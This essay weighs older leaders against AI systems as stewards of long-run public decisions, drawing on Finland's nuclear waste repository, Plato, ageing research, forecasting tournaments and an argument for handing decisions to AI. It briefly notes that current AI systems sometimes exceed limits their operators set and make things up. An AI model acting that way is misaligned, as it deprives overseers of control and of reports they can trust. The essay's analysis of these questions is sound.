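# Who should steer the long-run future: older, experienced leaders or AI systems

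## What it means to steer long-run decisions, and who the candidates are

Some public decisions have effects that outlast the people who make them. Governments choose sites for nuclear waste, set pension rules, build dams and sign treaties, and many of the people who live with the results have no say in the choice, often because they have not been born yet. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about who should hold this kind of power. One old answer is people with long experience, and more than half of the world's national leaders are over sixty. Much more recently, some writers have proposed that AI systems should take over many such decisions once they are capable enough.

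### A repository in Finland

In October 2026 Finland's government licensed the waste management company Posiva to run the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel. The site, Onkalo, lies about 430 metres down in 1.9-billion-year-old bedrock. Posiva will seal the fuel in copper canisters, lower them into holes in the rock, pack clay around them and plug each tunnel with concrete. According to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026), the fuel will stay highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years. Posiva expects its radioactivity to take about 100,000 years to fall to roughly that of the uranium ore it came from.

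The site's working life is shorter, though still longer than anyone's career. Posiva plans to bury about 3,300 canisters, at most 60 a year, until the 2120s, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). It will then backfill the tunnels, and the Finnish state will take over the records Posiva must keep and responsibility for the fuel. Posiva applied for a licence that runs only to the end of 2070, so a later government will have to decide again with about half the work still to do.

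Nearly everyone who will bear the risk after the site closes is absent from the decision and cannot vote on it, sue over it or write to the ministry. Waiting until they can speak for themselves would not help, because the fuel already exists. Most of the world's spent fuel is in temporary storage, and leaving it there is also a choice made on behalf of later people, who would have to guard it. Those who use the electricity benefit now, while a leak would harm other people much later, so self-interest gives the present generation only a weak reason to pay for a site that eNCA put at $1.16 billion. For the interests of later people to count, someone has to represent them without being asked. Finland's environment minister, Sari Multala, spoke of a "responsibility across generations". This role is usually called stewardship, which means making decisions on behalf of others, including people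 who will live later, under the expectation that one acts in their interest.

Pensions are a more ordinary case. A parliament that promises higher pensions out of future contributions commits people who are still at school, or not yet born, to payments they never agreed to. But a later parliament can amend a pension law, at some political risk. Retrieving 3,300 canisters from sealed rock would be much harder, so a steward needs to get that kind of decision right the first time, without counting on a successor to correct it.

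### Plato's ship

The best-known argument that steering is a job for experts is a parable in Book VI of Plato's *Republic*. Socrates describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but is rather deaf and short-sighted and knows little about seamanship. The sailors quarrel over who should take the helm, though none of them has studied navigation. They deny that it can be taught and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says otherwise. They beg the owner for the helm, kill rivals or throw them overboard, and drug the owner or get him drunk. Once they have the ship, they feast on its stores. They praise anyone who is clever at helping them get control as a fine navigator, and they call the one man who understands the seasons, the stars and the winds a useless stargazer.

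Socrates uses the parable of the ship to explain why philosophers look useless in a democracy. The ship's owner stands for the people, the sailors for politicians and the navigator for the philosopher. The parable works because winning the helm takes different skills from steering. This raises doubts about choosing leaders by election. It raises equal doubts about choosing them by seniority, because forty years in office are good evidence that someone can stay in office but much weaker evidence of other abilities.

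Plato thought that ruling was a real skill, slow to acquire, and that age and fitness to rule went together. *Gerontocracy* (Mohn, 2022) quotes his view that "it is for the elder man to rule and for the younger to submit", and later in the *Republic* philosophers must be fifty before they govern.

The parable leaves out how the destination is chosen. A navigator knows how to reach Corinth and whether the weather allows it, but he can't learn from the stars whether the ship should go there. One would expect the owner, or the people with cargo and lives aboard, to have a say in that. Choosing what a society should aim at (the ends) is different from choosing how to get there (the means). Plato would have resisted this division, because he thought philosophers know what is good, and so know the right port as well as the right course. If somebody has that knowledge, the ship needs only a navigator.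 But more skill at navigation, human or artificial, will not settle where to go if well-informed and sincere people continue to disagree about it.

Finnish law splits the work on Onkalo along roughly these lines. Political institutions set the safety requirements, which are in the Nuclear Energy Act and Decree. The Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) then spent more than four years checking whether the facility meets them. The facility is meant to store used fuel safely for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*. STUK expert Jarkko Kyllonen told AFP, in a report carried by Terra Daily, that the first 10,000 years matter a great deal for keeping the capsules intact, and that the main long-term dangers are corrosion and earthquakes during future ice ages. After STUK gave its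 opinion, the government made the decision.

People who know about copper and rock should assess corrosion and earthquakes, but their expertise gives them no special standing to decide how small a chance of a leak in the year 9000 is small enough. Public views on this seem to differ between countries. Plans for a similar site in France have met strong opposition, while Onkalo has had broader backing in Finland, though trust in the institutions involved may explain as much of that difference as any disagreement over acceptable risk.

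In practice, ends and means are hard to separate. A navigator who takes a quicker route through rougher water also decides how much danger the passengers should bear. Whoever controls all of the means will also set some of the ends, which is a reason to be careful with an AI system that is given a goal and chooses how to pursue it.

Plato's analogy of the state as a ship also leaves out future generations. Everyone with a stake in the ship's course is already on board, while most of the people affected by a state's long-run decisions will be born long after those decisions are made.

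### Trustees, delegates and degrees of AI involvement

Someone who acts for other people can be a delegate, who carries out those people's stated wishes, or a trustee, who acts on their own judgement of those people's interests. A steward of the living can be either, or a mixture of the two. A steward of people in the year 3000 can only be a trustee, because those people have stated no wishes. Since they can never complain, a trustee can easily mistake their own preferences for those of the beneficiaries, whether the trustee is an 80-year-old minister, a 20-year-old activist or an AI system.

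Gerontocracy means rule by the old, or a society in which the old hold a disproportionate share of power. Mohn traces the word to Jean-Jacques Fazy, a political activist in nineteenth-century France, whose pamphlet blamed the weakness of the country's government partly on the age of the men who ran it. People have since used the word more often as an insult than as a description. The practice is far older than the word, since a council of citizens aged sixty and over ruled Sparta. In *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’*, the legal historian Samuel Moyn uses the word more broadly, for "the empowerment of the old" in wealth and voting as well as in office.

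Defenders of elder rule cite experience and wisdom, while critics answer that old rulers will not live to see the results of their decisions. That criticism is strongest for decisions whose effects arrive in about twenty to sixty years. In a pension reform that matures in 2060, a forty-year-old leader has a personal stake that an eighty-year-old lacks. Age makes almost no difference for Onkalo, Finland's repository for spent nuclear fuel, because no leader will be alive for the period that matters most.

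AI systems can enter a decision to different degrees, and arguments about "AI in government" often go wrong because the two sides have different degrees in mind. Take the Onkalo licence as the example:

- An AI adviser informs a human decision. It might run thousands of corrosion and earthquake scenarios for STUK, whose staff would still write the opinion.
- An AI proxy speaks or votes for particular people. It might argue at a hearing on behalf of those who will live near the site in 2150.
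- An AI decider makes the decision itself. It would grant or refuse the licence.

A handoff is the transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems, so one AI decider in one licensing office doesn't qualify. A handoff could happen without any law to create it, because officials who always sign what an AI adviser recommends have in effect handed it the decision.

How much this should worry people depends partly on alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or the public intend. A system can do exactly what its makers intend and still not do what the public wants, even though it is steering the public's future.

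### Why the question is current

The median age of the world's national leaders was 63 in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026). Pew used the ages, as of 14 June 2026, of the leaders of 186 United Nations member states, mostly heads of government. It excluded six states whose leader's exact birth date it could not establish, and San Marino, where two people share the office equally. The youngest leader was Balen Shah, the prime minister of Nepal, at 36, and the oldest was Paul Biya, the president of Cameroon, at 93. Biya has been president for nearly 44 years, longer than 13 of the other leaders have been alive. Only 16 leaders were older than Donald Trump, who turned 80 on 14 June.

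A median of 63 is not very far from what American voters say they want. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of Americans put the ideal age for a president in the fifties, 24% in the sixties, and 3% in the seventies or above.

But a median across countries gives Iceland the same weight as India. In *One in ten people are older than 65*, Hannah Ritchie matched leaders to populations in more than 140 countries and found that three in four people live under a leader older than 65, and two in three under one older than 70. Populous countries tend to have older leaders than small ones.

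Some age gap between leaders and their populations is inevitable, because children count towards the median age but cannot hold office. Ritchie therefore also compared leaders with adults only. Leaders were still 20 years older on average, and were older than the median adult in 129 of 143 countries. The widest gap with the whole population is in Cameroon, where the median age is about 18 and the president is 75 years older. Only the Netherlands and Montenegro have leaders younger than the median inhabitant, by a year or two.

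Who counts as "the leader" can matter a lot for a single country. For Saudi Arabia, Pew Research Center counted King Salman, who is 90, while Ritchie counted Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is under 50. The choice makes little difference to the world figure, which Ritchie puts at about 64. In *The Age of World Leaders*, Stockemer and Kolodziejczyk (2025) followed heads of government from 1945 to 2023 and found that their average age was slightly above 60 in the 2020s, older than members of parliament or ministers.

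These figures don't show that old leaders decide badly, and they don't separate age from autocracy. Seven of the ten oldest leaders govern countries that the monitoring group Freedom House classes as "not free". In Ritchie's data, none of the 25 liberal democracies has a leader who has served more than ten years, while some autocrats have served more than forty. People may dislike old rulers partly because nobody can remove them, so anyone who compares old and young leaders across countries has to account for whether those leaders can be removed.

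The other change is in AI systems, which as of late 2026 can write and test software, process more documents than an official could read in a year, and work on a technical task for hours with little supervision. They also make errors and sometimes exceed the limits their operators set. They are already common as advisers. Ritchie, for example, compiled her dataset on the age of leaders with some help from Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, and asked readers to report any mistakes.

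### More than two candidates

The choice is wider than one between older leaders and AI systems. Younger people can govern, and a few do. Shah became prime minister in March 2026, after youth-led protests had helped to oust the previous government, and Iceland's prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, is 38. An AI adviser can serve a minister of any age, so how old decision-makers should be and how much they should use AI are separate questions. Even if an AI made the decisions, people would still be involved, because they train it, write down its goals, and may be able to switch it off.

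A steward does not need to be a single person or system. Finland's preparations for the final disposal of spent nuclear fuel took more than forty years, outlasted a series of governments, and involved a company, its owners, a regulator, a ministry and several parliaments. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, said that no single organisation could have built the repository, and that the stability of Finnish society was a precondition for the licence. Such a group can include people of different ages, and can use AI for some parts of its work but not others.

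The same five tests apply to each of these candidates, alone or in combination. Judgement is the ability to foresee a decision's effects and to choose well under uncertainty, which at Onkalo includes knowing how far to trust a forecast about copper in the year 9000. Concern for the future is the weight that a decision-maker actually gives, rather than claims to give, to people who will live later. Representation means finding out what absent people need and serving those needs. Legitimacy, or the right to decide, requires more than deciding well. STUK's engineers probably understand the repository better than any cabinet minister does, but Finnish law still leaves the licence to the government. The last test is whether people can replace the decision-maker, or at least reopen the decision. Posiva may not start until STUK has inspected the finished facility, and it must submit an updated case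 for the site's long-term safety within ten years of the licence.

A candidate can do well on one test and badly on another. Plato's navigator has judgement, and Plato assumes that he also cares where the passengers end up. The parable includes no way to take the helm back from him if he does not care.

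## What age and experience do to judgement

Cicero, Plutarch and Plato argued that older people should hold high office. Each relied on claims about how ageing and long practice affect the mind, and psychologists have since tested some of those claims.

### The classical case for elders

In *Old Age*, Cicero has Cato the Elder, a Roman statesman in his eighties, answer the complaint that old men do nothing useful in public life. Cato compares them to a ship's helmsman, who is not idle just because he sits quietly in the stern holding the tiller while others climb the masts, hurry along the gangways or pump out bilge water. He argues that great affairs depend on "deliberation, character, expression of opinion", and thinks that old people usually have more of these than the young.

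Cicero's argument needs two premises. The first, which few people would dispute, is that governing depends more on deliberation than on strength or speed. The second is that old people deliberate at least as well as younger ones, and Cicero supports this mostly with examples of distinguished old men. In the introduction to his translation of the dialogue, Peabody pointed out that Cicero bases his case on "what old age may be, rather than on what it generally is".

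In *An seni respublica gerenda sit*, Plutarch also says that an old man should take part in public affairs, but with conditions. He argues that complaints about the weakness of the old are really about illness, and that many young men are ill while many old men are vigorous. He is wary of anyone who first enters politics in old age, and compares such a man to Epimenides, who in legend fell asleep young and woke fifty years later. For Plutarch, then, practice qualifies a person, and age matters only because practice takes time. The old statesman should accept only dignified offices, and try to be excused even from those. He should also bring on younger politicians, and not be like an old tree that takes nourishment from the saplings around it. Plutarch's argument therefore requires more than Cicero's, because somebody must be able to tell a vigorous old man from a failing one, and old statesmen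 must be willing to make room for others.

Plato's guardians, the philosophers who govern his ideal city, reach power at fifty because their training lasts that long. After five years of philosophy, Plato sends them back down "into the den" for fifteen years of military and other offices, where they gain experience and show whether they can resist temptation. Only those who have distinguished themselves in every action and every branch of knowledge go on to rule. This selection matters more than their age, and it assumes that success in lesser offices shows who will do well in the highest one.

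All three writers assume that lessons from a long public life carry over to the decisions an old leader faces now. That is reasonable for a helmsman who has brought many ships into the same harbour, but much less obviously so for someone choosing an energy system for the next fifty years.

### What declines and what lasts

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and vocabulary. Fluid intelligence peaks near age twenty and then falls steadily. Crystallised intelligence keeps growing for decades and often stays high into the sixties. One common explanation for the decline in fluid intelligence is that processing slows and memory span shrinks, so an older person can hold fewer parts of an unfamiliar problem in mind at once. Knowledge compensates when the problem resembles an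 old one, because the person can recall an answer instead of working it out.

This two-way split is a simplification. In *The Asynchronous Rise and Fall of Different Cognitive Abilities*, Hartshorne and Germine combined results from 48,537 online participants with published norms for standard IQ and memory tests. Some abilities peaked around the end of secondary school. Others levelled off in early adulthood and began to decline in people's thirties, and a few peaked in their forties or later.

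Gignac and Zajenkowski (2025), in *Humans peak in midlife*, tried to combine many such curves into one. They collected published data on sixteen traits, including reasoning, memory span, knowledge, emotional intelligence and the main dimensions of personality, then put the scores on a common scale and weighted them. Petrova (2026), in *When do humans reach their psychological peak?*, describes the two versions they built. The conventional version gave 55% of the weight to standard intelligence tests and 45% to core personality traits, and peaked near 60. The broader version also included skills such as financial literacy and moral reasoning, and peaked between 55 and 60. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the people best suited to high-stakes decisions are unlikely to be under 40 or over 65. The median national leader falls just inside that range, while Donald Trump and Cameroon's Paul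 Biya are far above it.

Older adults are better at abandoning a failing project after spending money on it, which is valuable in anyone responsible for long-run projects such as dams or railways. They are worse at working out that the rules of a task have changed and adapting to the new ones. An older minister might therefore cancel a bad scheme sooner but take longer to notice that the assumptions behind a good one no longer hold.

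The peak deserves some caution. Most of the data are cross-sectional, meaning researchers tested people of different ages at one point in time. A 75-year-old may score below a 50-year-old because of ageing or because people born earlier had less schooling, and these data can't separate the two. The choice of weights also matters. In the conventional version, 85-year-olds score far below 18-year-olds, while in the broader one they score about the same. Both versions peak at a similar age, so the conclusion about late midlife looks sturdier than any about the very old. Neither version measures how good people's decisions were. The Stanford Center on Longevity also objects to the idea of a single peak, and compares human capability to a mountain range.

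The best evidence for Cicero's second premise comes from work on social conflict. In *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age*, Grossmann and colleagues (2010) ran two studies on a representative community sample. Participants read stories about conflicts between groups and between individuals, and predicted how each would unfold. Despite a decline in fluid intelligence, older participants considered several points of view, allowed for compromise and recognised the limits of their knowledge more often than young and middle-aged people did. Professional counsellors and wisdom researchers also considered the high-scoring answers wise.

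Later results are less favourable to elders. When Grossmann and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Aging and Wisdom* (2012) with random samples from the American Midwest and greater Tokyo, wise reasoning rose with age among the Americans but not among the Japanese. Culture may therefore determine how early people learn it. A review of research on ageing and decision making, also called *Aging and wisdom*, cites a further study by Grossmann and Kross that found no age difference in how wisely American adults reasoned about personal conflicts. Both age groups in that study reasoned better about other people's problems than about their own. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, a meta-analysis of six studies, put this gap at about a third of a standard deviation, but included too few studies to check for publication bias. The 2010 result came from stories about strangers, whereas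 leaders are usually parties to the conflicts they settle, so it probably overstates an old leader's advantage.

A further limit is that Grossmann and colleagues scored how people reasoned about a conflict, not whether their predictions were right. Humility and attention to other points of view are good habits in a steward, but people who have them can still make wrong predictions.

### When experience produces skill

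Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying professionals whose intuitions work. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed. The paper describes commanders of firefighting crews who rarely compare options. A commander recognises the situation from more than a decade of real and imagined fires, thinks of one plan, imagines carrying it out and acts if it seems to work. The paper also describes nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first explain how.

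Kahneman and Klein describe skilled intuition as recognition, which can develop only under two conditions. The environment must provide reliable cues, such as signs that a floor is about to give way, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Without both, years on the job make people more confident but little more skilled. They add that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one.

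Suppose a 65-year-old minister approves a large dam in 2026 and wants to know whether it will still be a good decision in 2076.

- Practice is scarce. A fire commander attends fires throughout a career, while a minister might approve two or three dams.
- Feedback comes too late. The minister would be 115 when the fifty-year results came in.
- Even late feedback would be ambiguous. By 2076 rainfall, farming, energy prices and a dozen later governments will all have affected how the dam turns out, and a historian would struggle to isolate the part that the original decision played.
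- The cues may have stopped being reliable. Results from dams approved in 1976 are available now, but those dams were built for a different climate and economy. Besides, anyone can read about them, so they give no special advantage to a person who was alive at the time.

Meanwhile the minister gets plenty of quick feedback about other things, such as whether the bill passed, whether the newspapers liked it and whether the valley's voters turned against the government. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some parts of a job and none at others. Professionals who do well at the short-term parts tend to become overconfident about the long-term ones, where news of their failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Long-serving politicians know a great deal about staying in power and, like Plato's sailors, may sincerely mistake this for knowing how to steer.

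Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as close to impossible for anybody. They rely on research by Philip Tetlock (2005), in which highly educated and experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. That seems right for wars and revolutions, but some of what a fifty-year decision depends on is more predictable. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2076 is already in their teens or older, so a pension ministry can usefully estimate the number of claimants. The estimate comes from population tables, though, which a thirty-year-old actuary can read as well as a seventy-year-old.

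The young have had no feedback on fifty-year decisions either, so none of this favours them. Older leaders have also seen many problems that do repeat within a career. Agencies underestimate costs and stop inspecting when budgets shrink. Officials hold back bad news until it is too late to act on it. In a crisis some colleagues panic and others become reckless, and someone who has been through five crises has a fair idea of the signs. This knowledge matters for the dam because someone will have to inspect it every year until 2076. An experienced minister may be no better than anyone else at predicting the river, but is more likely to ask who will pay the inspectors in 2050.

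Klein devised a procedure, the premortem, that uses this kind of experience without relying on anyone's forecast. Before a project starts, the team imagines that the plan has failed disastrously. Each member has two minutes to write down why, and then a facilitator collects the reasons from each person in turn, starting with the leader. People think of more criticisms when they take the failure as certain. The exercise also gives doubters permission to speak, which they tend to lose as an organisation commits to a plan.

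### Leaders and armed conflict

National leaders tend to be healthier, better educated and more ambitious than other people their age, so figures for the general population may overstate a particular president's decline. Most leaders also belong to the higher social classes by the time they take office, which may be a disadvantage. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, Brienza and Grossmann (2017) surveyed 2,145 people online and tested 299 in a laboratory, and found that people of higher social class reasoned less wisely about conflicts with others. The result held after they controlled for fluid and crystallised abilities, though their participants were not politicians.

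Evidence on leaders themselves comes mainly from records of armed conflict. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were generally more likely to start militarised disputes and to escalate them. The pattern was strongest in regimes between democracy and autocracy. But in personalist regimes, where one individual holds most of the power, the relative risk of conflict fell as the leader aged.

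This may not count against Cicero, because countries don't pick their leaders at random. Voters who expect a war might prefer an older and more experienced candidate, in which case the threat of war would explain the leader's age. To avoid this problem, *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) looks only at very close elections between candidates of widely different ages. Luck almost decides who wins such elections, so countries that narrowly chose the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that narrowly chose the younger one. Countries where the older candidate won were much less likely to engage in military conflict. The effect was larger in established democracies and in presidential systems where the president's party controlled the legislature.

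The close-election result deserves more weight for democracies because it removes the most obvious alternative explanation. It still does not isolate age, since an older winner also belongs to a different generation and has usually spent longer in politics, and any of these could explain the caution. The result also does not extend to autocrats, who never face a close and fair election.

Bertoli and colleagues also give an example of how long the effects of a leader's error can last. During the Crimean War, the Austrian emperor Franz Josef, aged 23, broke with Russia against the strong advice of the 80-year-old statesman Prince Metternich. The break set off a rivalry in the Balkans that helped lead to the First World War, which Franz Josef entered at 83. One case proves little, but in this one the old adviser was right about consequences that came after his death.

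Age is also easy to confuse with years in office. A president who first wins power at 75 is old but new to the job, while a dictator who seized power at 30 may be a veteran at 55. Calin and Prins, who study American presidents, point out that most research on leaders' experience and military conflict measures experience by age and tenure. They looked instead at the offices each president had held before. The distinction between age and tenure matters because the two can have different effects. A leader who has appointed every general and minister may hear little disagreement from them, so feedback can get worse as experience grows.

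Other people also respond to a leader's age. *Alternation through Death* (2018) covers 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and reports that violent rebellion was less likely under older dictators, with no such effect in democracies. The proposed explanation is that opponents of an old dictator can wait for him to die.

### Incapacity in office

Gignac (2025), in *Worried about turning 60?*, reports that overall functioning begins to fall from about 65 and falls faster after 75, but that some people keep their reasoning speed and memory well into later life while others do not. Voters can therefore infer less about a person's mind from their age in the years when the risk of serious decline is greatest. This supports Plutarch's claim that infirmity and age are different things, but his assumption that somebody will notice the infirmity and act on it is much weaker.

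A leader's family, doctors and closest staff are best placed to notice decline, but most of them have reasons to keep quiet. Some are loyal, and many would lose their jobs if the leader left. Decline is usually gradual, and staff can hide much of it by shortening the leader's working day and preparing notes for every meeting. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke in 1919, his wife and doctor concealed from the public how ill he was. Wilson was 62, so an age limit of 70 or 75 would not have helped.

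Joe Biden was 81 when he debated Donald Trump in June 2024. He repeatedly lost his thread on live television, and less than four weeks later he withdrew from the presidential race. The journalists Jake Tapper and Alex Thompson reported in *Original Sin* (2025) that his family and aides had hidden his decline. Biden has rejected that account. The debate is poor evidence about the quality of his decisions in office, but many voters first saw the problem clearly there, because no official procedure had revealed it to them. The American constitution lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but the president chooses nearly all of them.

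The two usual remedies are ability tests and age limits. Gignac prefers to assess individuals, though he notes that fixed limits are often considered justifiable for jobs that demand constant attention and good memory. International airline pilots must retire at 65, and many countries retire air traffic controllers between 56 and 60. Testing is fairer to a capable 78-year-old and can also identify a 60-year-old whose abilities are failing. But doctors know how to screen for dementia, not for poor long-run judgement. To validate a test of long-run judgement, researchers would have to know whose fifty-year decisions had turned out well, which is the same feedback leaders lack. A pass would therefore show little more than that a leader can still follow an argument.

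Age limits are crude. A limit of 65 would exclude a large share of the people who now lead countries, many of them probably at or near their best. In a country with a free press and doctors whom the leader can't dismiss, a yearly examination with published results seems better for leaders past seventy or so, since it excludes fewer capable people and would catch some who are failing. Where no such doctors exist, a fixed limit is harder to manipulate, because a birth date is hard to hide and nobody needs to trust an examiner. A strong enough leader can still get rid of the limit, however. Uganda's constitution barred anyone over 75 from standing for president until parliament removed the limit in December 2017. President Yoweri Museveni, then 73, stood again in 2021.

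## What AI systems could bring to long-run decisions

AI systems do not have strokes or develop dementia, and a developer can test the same model thousands of times before anyone relies on it. But they go out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a benchmark on which models got worse at predicting events as their training data aged. Their performance on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years, and looking up recent articles made up for only part of the loss. The company that runs an outdated model can replace it, which is much easier than replacing an old president.

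### The argument for handoff

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually transfer most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. AI systems would first have to meet several conditions, starting with alignment, so the essay does not recommend giving control to any present system. It favours an eventual handoff because AI systems could be more virtuous, more intellectually capable and faster than people when making decisions.

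Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have each virtue only to a limited degree because evolution shaped them without regard to morality. Developers build AI systems with moral aims in mind, so on this argument there is less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous a future system could be. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that AI systems are already "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people", and would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office.

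The capability premise is almost entirely about systems that nobody has built yet. The essay's examples include dividing up resources in space and protecting civilisations from threats that a small group could create with future technology. Bentham's Bulldog admits that current models struggle with long tasks and make things up, but expects rapid progress to reduce these problems.

Present models already read and write much faster than people, but that would justify giving them long-run decisions only if governments had to decide faster than people can. Bentham's Bulldog expects this to happen during a period of very rapid technological progress. Few of today's long-run decisions require such speed. STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, took more than four years to assess the Onkalo repository. An AI system might have shortened the analysis, but there was no need to decide on the licence faster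 than people could. Deciding quickly can also leave people who object to a decision too little time to find out about it.

If a system were better than people in all three ways, and people could verify this, keeping humans in charge would mean accepting worse decisions. No one yet knows whether such a system is possible, but researchers can measure how capable present systems are and how quickly they are improving.

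### Forecasting tournaments

Foresight is the easiest part of judgement to score. In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for future events, such as OpenAI filing for a stock-market listing by a certain date, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten of its strongest human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In four tournaments between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20.0. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions about events that resolved between January and May. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26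 for the following season, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck.

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

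The Cup got more press coverage than the team comparison but is weaker evidence. It has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck strongly affects who comes first among hundreds of entrants. The entrants are also not necessarily the best human forecasters. When Wilson ranked Pros and bots individually for the summer season, four Pros finished ahead of every bot.

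A different test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several systems was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed this. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone, although they do better when they discuss questions and update their answers. The institute itself says that its comparison becomes less reliable as those predictions age.

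Good Judgment's other main objection, that a model may be repeating market prices, matters more for long-run decisions. The institute had found earlier that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had access to. A bot that repeats the market price will usually be accurate, but it adds no new information. A model asked about the state of Finland's bedrock in 2150 would have no market price to repeat.

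Even if the best systems are now about level with excellent human forecasters, that result covers only short-term questions, since the Cup runs for four months. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but the period is still less than a year. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting firm Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, though good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

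AI systems may eventually be able to practise long-run decisions in a way that no person can. A developer can give a model information from before a certain date, ask it what happened next, and repeat the exercise as often as necessary with different instructions. A model could in principle practise on dams that governments approved in 1976, which would ease the lack of feedback that limits human ministers. But modern training text includes a lot about what happened after 1976, and telling a model to ignore it does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in forecasting scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcome. A developer could train a model only on text from before 1976, but there would be much less text, and the model would still have only one history to learn from.

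### Long tasks and reliability

Running a dam or a pension system requires good predictions, but also long pieces of work in which early mistakes affect later steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

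The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons were roughly five times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about three hours at 80%. Even 80% is low for public administration. A ten-step plan whose steps each have an 80% chance of success will succeed about 11% of the time if nobody catches the errors along the way.

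The trend is steep enough that these numbers will soon be out of date. The kind of task they measure will change more slowly. Developers can train models on software tasks, and METR can score those tasks, because someone can check the result soon after the model finishes. Judging whether a pension reform was wise takes much longer.

### Letting AI design the rules

Some experiments come closer to government, because AI systems designed the rules people followed in a game. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer, Tacchetti and colleagues gave players unequal sums of money. Each player chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew before the players received their shares. An AI system designed the rule for dividing the fund. The researchers trained it on simulated players, modelled on real ones, to find the rule that would win the most votes. Real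 players then voted between that rule and several alternatives, such as equal shares for everyone, and a majority preferred the AI's rule. It partly made up for the unequal starting sums and gave less to players who had contributed only a small share of their money.

Koster and colleagues followed this with *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), which is closer to the problem of stewardship. Players received resources from a shared pool and could keep the proceeds or return some with interest. If too many players kept everything, the pool ran down and there was less to hand out in later rounds. This time the researchers trained the system to maximise the players' total return. It learned to give out more when the pool was full and to temporarily cut the allocations of players who gave little back. Its policy produced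 a larger and more equal surplus than the standard rules they compared it with. They then studied the policy and wrote a simpler version that people could understand, which the players liked better.

These results are impressive examples of AI finding ways to reach a goal. The system found a way to sustain a shared resource that wasn't among the standard rules, and it worked with real people, who don't always behave as economic models predict. But the researchers chose the goals, votes in the first experiment and total return in the second, and neither result would help a government choose between them.

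The later rounds are also a poor stand-in for later generations. A player who empties the pool in round five still faces the consequences in round ten, whereas a government that empties an aquifer may leave them to people who had no part in the decision. A fishing industry that dislikes a quota can also lobby, hide its catch or campaign for a different government, and the players could do none of these things. A real planner would have to cope with all of these problems, and the system had no practice with them.

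### From good answers to good decisions

Bentham's Bulldog also relies on the claim that AI models generally give far more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people do. Many users would probably agree, but giving more reasonable answers falls well short of showing that the same systems would make better decisions.

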